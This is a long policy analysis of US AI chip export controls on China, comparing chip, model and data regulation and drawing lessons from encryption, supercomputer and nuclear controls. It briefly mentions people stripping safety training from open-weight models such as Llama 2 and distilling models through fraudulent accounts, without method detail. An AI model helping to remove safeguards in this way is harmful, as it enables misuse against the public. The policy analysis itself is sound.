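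Only 240,000 of the chips both use HBM and have a secure domestic supply. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also relied on processor dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, up from two million in the earlier report, and says that production would have been much lower without them. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace these dies, which would leave memory as the limit on production.

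If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and it does 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so its total output would be about 200 times as large (73 × 2.7 ≈ 200). By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory should fall to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, because SMIC cannot match the factories that make Nvidia's chips.

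Other estimates support this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued for keeping the controls and calculated that Huawei's computing output would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimates, and called this assumption very aggressive. Epoch AI now thinks that Huawei made about that many. Analysts had underestimated Huawei's production, but Nvidia had grown so much that the comparison hardly changed.

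Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's can also obscure how much Huawei is growing. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028, but close to the world's total AI compute at the end of 2025. Huawei's projected growth is not much of a threat if American officials want a lead, but it is a serious one if they want to keep China below some fixed level of AI capability.

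### Minerals and allies

China produces nearly all of the world's gallium and refines about 90 percent of its rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. It began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after BIS announced its controls on HBM.

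In October 2025, after BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries, China announced a much broader rule on rare earths. Much like the American foreign direct product rule, it would have required licenses even for foreign-made goods, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The two governments suspended both measures the next month. China's threat was effective, because BIS gave up a tool it had introduced only weeks earlier. Other mineral restrictions have different causes, such as China's April 2025 licensing of rare earths, which was a response to American tariffs.

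Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies. Each side can therefore damage the other, which makes the controls more likely to be traded in negotiations.

Some of the harm from the controls falls on allied countries, which have little say in them. In the fall of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. Its parent was on the Entity List, so the new subsidiary rule would have covered Nexperia too. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of chips. The Dutch had their own reasons to intervene, but the timing drew them into a dispute between the United States and China.

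Chatham House sees inconsistent US policy as a separate problem. Its examples include the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule and the split between the White House and Congress over sales to China. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan factories years ahead, so frequent changes hurt them even when a particular change favors them. Chatham House thinks this uncertainty gives other countries a reason to build AI systems that depend less on the United States.

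### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The most common argument against the controls is that they will eventually produce the independent Chinese chip industry that the US government fears. This argument depends on several premises, some better supported by evidence than others.

- **Chinese companies buy domestic chips because they cannot get American ones.** This is partly true. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can. But Beijing also steers companies toward domestic suppliers. The Institute for Progress expects it to create artificial demand for Huawei whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure.
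- **Beijing would not have pushed as hard without the controls.** China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the AI chip rules. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, and they gave private companies such as Tencent a reason to join it. They did not start it.
- **More customers will make Chinese chips better.** This is plausible for software. Nvidia improved its programming tools by working with demanding customers, and Epoch AI thinks that Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei. The process has only begun, and Huawei's tools remain years behind.
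- **More revenue will lead to more chips.** In the short run it mostly cannot, because Huawei can already sell nearly everything it makes. It needs HBM and better chipmaking machines, and the controls on equipment restrict its access to the machines. Money matters more over a longer period, since the Chinese memory maker CXMT could increase its HBM capacity tenfold between the end of 2026 and 2030.
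- **Selling American chips would keep China dependent.** The H200 sales were a test of this, and so far the result is negative. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that they do not appear to have changed China's drive for self-sufficiency. It suggests that Beijing is using imported chips as a temporary bridge while domestic production grows.

Jensen Huang similarly argues that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This works within a single data center, and Huawei plans to link 8,192 Ascend chips in one system. But it does not work for the country as a whole, because Huawei's chips are both weaker and fewer than Nvidia's.

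The quantities also favor the controls in the short run. Selling the full amount allowed under the January 2026 terms, just under a million H200s, would have given China more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. To make up for the lost sales under a ban, Huawei would have to more than double its production in the same year, which the memory shortage rules out.

The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s. If the controls lead China to develop its own advanced lithography machines several years earlier, the United States will lose leverage it could have used later. Nobody can estimate that effect well, because it depends on engineering problems that Chinese companies have not yet solved. Much of the disagreement is about timing. People who expect the next few years of AI development to be decisive have good reason to accept a stronger Huawei later, but that reason is weaker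 for anyone who expects a long competition.

### What the controls caused

The effects on manufacturing are the easiest to attribute to the controls. SMIC has no EUV machines because the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not let ASML sell it any. As a result, SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next chips. Huawei has shrunk its processor dies, probably to reduce losses from defects.

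There is also good evidence that the controls reduced how much compute China bought. According to the House license records, BIS approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies applied to send. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed, and Beijing held up some deliveries. Even so, 3.4 million chips is more than twice Huawei's expected output for 2026.

The controls' effect on Chinese AI models is harder to separate from other causes. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan attributed the Chinese laboratories' shortage of compute to the controls, the weakness of domestic chips and a lack of capital. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

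The effect of the controls can't be tested properly because no one can observe how China would have progressed without them. Epoch AI's comparison of models begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it cannot show whether Chinese models fell further behind once controls began. A steady lag of about seven months could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they stopped China from catching up.

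The French company Mistral offers a rough comparison. It could buy any chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, while an Alibaba model released the month before scored 139.4. Access to chips is not enough by itself. But Mistral is much smaller than Alibaba, so the comparison does not show how well Alibaba would have done with unlimited chips.

The November 2026 rule may provide better evidence. Researchers could compare Chinese laboratories that relied heavily on foreign data centers with those that mostly used chips in China, before and after the February 2027 deadline. If the controls matter, the first group should fall further behind. But American AI companies were tightening access to their models in the same month, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. A laboratory that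 loses both its rented chips and its access to American models could slow down for either reason.

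## Regulating chips compared with regulating models or data

Whether the chip controls are worth their cost depends partly on what governments could regulate instead. A developer needs chips, data and algorithms to produce a model, and Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that chips are the best of these to regulate. Their case has five premises. Chips are detectable, excludable (whoever holds them can keep others from using them) and quantifiable. A few companies supply them, and the most capable models need a great many of them. On the first four premises, they rated the possible targets as follows:

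| Property | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

### How the premises hold up in 2026

Large data centers are still easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts. Small clusters are harder to spot. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 would need about 2.7 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers. Finding a data center also does not reveal what its computers are doing. Software can recognize AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work.

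Excluding users has worked less well in practice. A chip can do only one user's work at a time, and its owner can unplug it. But smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent more abroad. It is fair to rate excludability "high" for chips leaving the factory, but "medium" for chips that have been through a few resellers. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) similarly considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold.

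Officials can count chips, but a single performance figure can mislead them, as TPP did with the H20. Chip supply is still highly concentrated. The main exception is Huawei, which makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The importance of compute is harder to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave the same rate in November. Developers would be unlikely to spend so much on compute if it didn't benefit them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot forecasts slower releases without overseas chips, which also suggests that compute matters.

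On the other hand, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that training compute no longer determines what the best models can do. An ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each answer. The extra reasoning and attempts also need chips, so the argument weakens the case for limiting training runs more than the case for limiting chip sales.

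### Compute thresholds in model laws

Laws on AI models often use training compute to determine which models they cover. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All covered developers must report critical incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for developers with that much revenue.

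These laws apply to American and European developers who bought their chips legally, whom export controls miss. But the thresholds only roughly identify the most capable models. DeepSeek trained V3 with only about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, yet R1, which was built on V3, came close to the frontier. Training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but the Act does not adjust it automatically.

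Enforcement depends on what developers declare. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check reported training compute. The EU threshold and a 2023 US order that President Trump revoked did not count the compute used to run models. Ansari considers thresholds useful for picking out models that need a closer look, but not enough without rules on how people use the models.

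### Controlling model weights

A company can control who uses its trained model fairly well by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access. Once it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Barnett puts the size of the top open models at about 1 terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. He classifies the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. Even if a company deleted a model, it might be unable to prove to another government that no copies remained.

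The United States briefly tried to control exports of model weights as it does exports of chips. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created the classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a license to send them abroad, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 partner countries. The rule also covered some weights that foreign developers produced with controlled chips.

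Classification 4E091 left out published model weights, since American export law generally does not cover public information. A company would therefore have needed a license to send its weights privately to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them online for everyone. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026 without ever enforcing it, so it provides little evidence about whether a weight control could work.

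On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but it exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

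The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing could affect the global supply of such models more than Washington can. The simpler licensing suggests that Beijing does not want to stop their release. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use a restricted model and collect its answers.

### Rules on data

Data is even easier to copy than weights, and far more people already have it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that much text takes up about 59 terabytes and fits on three large hard drives. Much of the text in such datasets comes from public websites, so a government cannot keep it from a rival.

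Copyright law gives authors a claim against companies that copy their work, but lawsuits take years. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that follows the litigation. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books paid authors but did not require the company to withdraw any models.

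Privacy regulators have similar trouble. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from online photographs. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the fine unenforceable.

Data controls are more promising when the data is scarce and unpublished. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted transfers of genetic data on more than 100 Americans to China and several other countries. A similar rule could cover laboratory data on dangerous viruses, which a developer cannot gather from the web, but it would not slow the development of general-purpose models.

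### Better algorithms

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability. This is the most serious objection to regulating chips, and its force depends on how fast the requirement falls.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using their scores on 38 tests. They then fitted the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. To find k, they compared models within three families from Meta. The models in each family differ mainly in size, so differences in capability show what extra compute buys. The average was k = 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could reach the same capability with compute divided by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The result is very sensitive to k, and the three families gave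 answers between 1 and 50.

Other estimates vary as much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It is based on the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of ability.

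| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a 10²⁶-operation ability takes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times (2 to 50) | 12 months |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months |

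MIRI's method is the least reliable, because each trend depends on only a few models. Epoch AI notes that such trends sometimes give absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. But even the slowest rate in the table would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

The usual reply is that better methods also help the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", which lets each developer reach a higher level than before. The developer with the most compute still reaches each new ability first.

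Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good methods, and both developers' compute grows fivefold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, the smaller developer's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level in about 10 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, it takes about 7 months. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival some months behind, but they cannot keep it below a fixed level for long.

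That is a bigger problem for a government that wants to prevent some dangerous ability altogether. At 40 percent utilization, one RTX 5090 gaming card can do about 5 × 10²¹ operations in a year at 16-bit precision. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today, and better methods cut that number tenfold each year. In a little over four years, a single card could produce it with a year of computing. If the number fell threefold each year, reaching that point would take about nine years. Barnett warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible at that point.

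Those dates may be too early, because some improvements help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without various improvements for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold at small scale, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They traced most of the remaining gain to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. The more important was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶.

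If this pattern continues, someone with one gaming card will get much less from new methods than the averages imply. But Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated the results as far as 10²³. Epoch AI's author also thinks better data accounts for most of the recent progress. Small developers can use better data too, and one of the best sources is another company's model.

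### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with about 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

American companies and officials allege that Chinese developers are distilling American models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax allegedly accounted for 13 million of them and redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

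The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

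If the allegations are true, distillation could undercut the chip controls, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) suggests, because a Chinese developer would benefit from American chips without buying or renting any. Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. It has long supported the controls and competes with the companies it accuses, but the quantities give its argument some support. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That much data could improve a model's reasoning or coding a lot late in training, but the developer would first need a capable model.

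Distillation also works only after someone else has built the stronger model, so it can help a rival narrow the gap but offers no obvious way to take the lead.

Chip law can do little about distillation, because the buyer receives only text. The main defense is for the company selling model access to check its customers and block suspicious ones. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026), as of October 2026 the US government had not put the accused developers on the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

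### Intent and small models

Regulators also cannot tell from the chips alone what a buyer intends to do, since the same chips can be used to design a medicine or a poison. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and note that export controls target whole countries and organizations partly because governments cannot reliably see what people do with chips. As a result, the controls also hinder harmless research in those countries. Supporters can reply that licensing at least gives officials a chance to ask who the buyer is, though they may get a false answer.

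Chip controls can miss capable models that take little computing power to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures better than any earlier system in 2020, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. At 40 percent utilization, 100 H100s could do that much work in about a month, while the November 2026 rule on rented computing power starts at about 758 H100s. The revoked US order of 2023 addressed small models by setting a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences. That approach can work for model developers who cooperate, but a similarly low threshold for chips would bring many ordinary university laboratories under the controls.

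Large models become a similar problem once their weights are public. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but Barnett notes that a cluster of a few can run it. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, including a factor of about 3 from better algorithms. Sastry and colleagues do not claim that chip rules can cover such cases, and they recommend other policies for them.

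### One danger, three routes

Suppose a government wants to prevent AI-assisted cyberattacks on power grids. An attacker could get a suitable model in three ways.

| Attacker | Chip rule | Model rule |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign military trains its own model with 10²⁶ operations | Can block or delay it | Has no hold on it |
| A criminal gang subscribes to an American company's model | Does not apply | Can stop it |
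| The gang downloads an open-weight model | Too few chips to notice | Too late after release |

The military would need about 29,000 H200s for 100 days. It would have to deceive many sellers or smuggle chips on a large scale, and the power supply might reveal the effort. California has no authority over a foreign military, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

The gang with a subscription doesn't buy chips. It uses a model that the American company runs on legally owned chips in its own data center. A rule on models could require the company to verify customers, watch for attempts to break into computers and close suspicious accounts. SB 53 requires companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require those measures. Most of the necessary tools exist. Ansari considered 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use models, and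 found commercial technology in use for 15 of them. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

In the last case, one server with eight H200s can hold a 1-terabyte model in memory. The gang can remove the model's safeguards, and no company sees its requests. A rule requiring tests before release might have kept the weights private, but only in a country that had one. After release, the government has to rely on grid operators to fix their software and on police to find the gang.

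A data rule would not help in any of these cases because developers can learn about software flaws from public code. If the danger were a biological weapon, restricting unpublished virus data might make all three routes harder.

### Where the rules support each other

Chip records could help enforce model laws. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, but its cloud provider's records show that it rented 20,000 H100s for 100 days. At 40 percent utilization, those chips could have done about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer may have used the rest for experiments or for serving customers, but the gap would give officials a reason to ask.

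Tests of models can in turn show when compute limits are out of date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide system for pausing large training runs, but they concede that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. Regulators would need a wide safety margin, because such tests can miss dangerous abilities.

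Chip rules and model rules also work at different times. Barnett argues that governments should control training, because once a dangerous model exists, they would have to monitor even the small clusters that can run it. That favors chip rules before a model exists and access rules afterward, for as long as the developer keeps the weights private. Chatham House, which doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, recommends combining compute thresholds, limits on how people use models, and identity checks by cloud providers. Evading all three would be harder than evading one. But Chatham House warns that if each country builds its own version, evaders will look for gaps between them. The EU and California compute thresholds already differ by a factor of ten.

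## Lessons from controls on encryption, supercomputers and nuclear material

Governments restricted other powerful technologies long before AI chips, and the results varied widely. American limits on encryption software largely collapsed in the 1990s. Limits on supercomputers lasted longer, but officials repeatedly raised them as ordinary computers became faster. Controls on nuclear material have held up for more than half a century, despite some serious failures.

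### Encryption: software that anyone could copy

For most of the Cold War, US law classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a separate license for each customer. In 1992 the government agreed to speed up approval for certain software with keys of no more than 40 bits, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). A key is the secret number used to decrypt a message. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years.

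In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than U.S. export rules allowed, and it soon spread around the world. The Customs Service investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges, as he recounts in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a lawsuit against the rules.

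While that investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read, so a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. The publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from export controls, but never got an answer. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about exporting a floppy disk of source code that was already in print, the department ruled that he needed a license for the disk but not for the book containing the same code.

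A December 1996 rule kept the distinction between printed and electronic source code, as Karn (1997) pointed out. The following year, activists bought the source code for a later version of PGP in 12 printed volumes and took the 6,000 pages to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*.

The rules were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in February 1995 because he needed the government's permission to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and later that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. An appeals court agreed in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote in the court's opinion that the rules gave officials "boundless discretion" over scientific expression.

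The case was a less clear victory for free speech than people often remember. The court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 the original judge ruled against Bernstein because he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

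In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) relaxed controls on encryption exports in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to non-government customers abroad, generally after a technical review. Programmers could post free encryption source code online if they emailed the bureau the code's web address. Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained illegal, but the bureau said that posting code where anyone could download it would not count as knowingly exporting it to those countries.

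The controls had an effect while they lasted. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and a separate version for export was expensive. Diffie and Landau argue that the rules therefore kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products, even inside the United States. That helped agencies that wanted to read large volumes of everyday messages, but did little against a foreign government or a criminal willing to install PGP.

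Encryption controls are a better guide to controls on model weights and algorithms than to controls on chips, because an H100 can't be reproduced by scanning a book, as encryption code could. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, which left the same gap as the exemption for printed code.

### Supercomputers: a limit that kept moving

In the 1990s the United States controlled computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while the government essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran. China, Russia, India and other countries in the third tier could buy computers up to a certain speed without a license. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the following limits for civilian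 buyers in that tier. The figures for 1992 and 1994 are general limits that predate the tiers.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. From 1996 it doubled about every 15 months, slightly faster than the performance of Nvidia's data-center GPUs has grown.

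Officials raised the limit because ordinary computers were catching up with it. By 2004 many new desktops exceeded the 1996 limit of 7,000 MTOPS. But officials also raised it sooner than they had to. They justified the 2002 increase by predicting that ten companies would soon sell 32-processor Intel Itanium servers, which would reach about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that only one of the ten was making such a server. The prediction had come from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently.

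Clusters were a more basic problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had linked readily available computers into clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. The fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so by simple addition about 20 of them would reach that level. A research center in India had built a cluster, and American weapons scientists said that the skills to do so were available worldwide. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective.

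The Defense Department partly disagreed. In October 2001 its analysts found that a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer, and experts at Los Alamos said that clusters were harder to run than to build. Both points were reasonable then, but software improved, and clusters have since become the standard way to build a supercomputer.

MTOPS also left out memory speed and the connections between processors, as TPP does now. Officials did not establish which military uses they were trying to prevent. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a 958-MTOPS Cray, and a 1998 study listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report on the August 2000 increase discussed only 22 of them.

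Enforcement abroad depended on the buyer's government. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules, and moving them to a commercial center took two years of negotiation. A Chinese military institute got a Sun Microsystems computer that was returned to the United States in 1997. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998, and McLoughlin and Fergusson report that it later denied access to some advanced machines.

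Congress had required officials to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to third-tier countries. By January 2002 they were about 700 inspections behind, partly because the requirement still covered machines that were no longer advanced enough to control. A law that required permanent checks on every AI chip would create a similar backlog unless BIS could drop old models.

Allied support weakened at the same time. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated exports through CoCom, a committee that could block a member's sale. It dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide for itself, even when another member has refused the same sale. Washington also acted alone when it suited American companies. Japan protested when Washington loosened supercomputer limits in 1993, and Washington made the 2002 increase without the agreement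 of the other Wassenaar members.

### Nuclear material: what inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. The agency aims to detect a missing quantity before a country could turn it into a weapon. Its deadline is one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

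Inspectors work much like auditors. An operator divides its plant into areas and keeps accounts for each one. At intervals it takes stock, and inspectors compare the result with

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 109, then 1 kilogram is missing. Inspectors weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory, because an operator could falsify its books. Between visits they rely on cameras and on uniquely marked seals that nobody can open and close again without leaving a trace. If a container's seal is intact, they do not have to measure its contents again.

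Measurement errors limit this method in large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. AI chips, like sealed fuel rods, are easier to account for because they come in whole units with serial numbers. But hidden chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation.

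### Why inspectors missed Iraq's programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear center near Baghdad and found all the declared reactor fuel there. In other buildings at the site, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment and starting up a larger plant at Tarmiya. The inspectors' accounts were correct, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. The agency could in principle have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had too little information to know where to look.

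After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it also planned to take the declared fuel and make a bomb from it between inspections, but war interrupted the plan. Inspectors discovered the full programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

The IAEA then began testing surface dust for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, which can reveal work that an operator has tried to hide. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. These countries must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and admit inspectors to other locations at as little as 24 hours' notice. Iraq had bought much of its equipment from European companies, so in 1992 the main supplier countries also agreed on common export controls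 for dual-use goods.

North Korea showed both the value and the limits of better inspections. In 1992, laboratory analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection, expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 could have them by the 1970s. Inspections were only one reason the number stayed lower. Many countries could rely on an ally's protection or decided they did not want a bomb.

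### How AI chips compare

These histories suggest five conditions that help a control last.

| Condition | Encryption | Supercomputers | Nuclear material | AI chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scarcity | None | Weak, since clusters used ordinary parts | Strong | Strong for new chips, weaker for chips already sold |
| Few suppliers | No | At first, mainly the United States and Japan | Yes | Yes |
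| Slow substitution | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Allied agreement | Weak | Strong until 1994, then weak | Strong | Partial |
| Inspection rights | None | Weak | Strong in most countries | Weak |

Chips are easiest to control through their supply. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that so few plants are involved in making them that governments could halt production if they had to. Halting production was never possible for encryption software, and hardly possible for the mass-market processors in early clusters.

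Controls on chips can tolerate some past smuggling because a smuggled chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years. But they cannot rely on a fixed danger level, as the IAEA does for plutonium. The computing power needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while a bomb will need about as much plutonium in 2036 as it does now.

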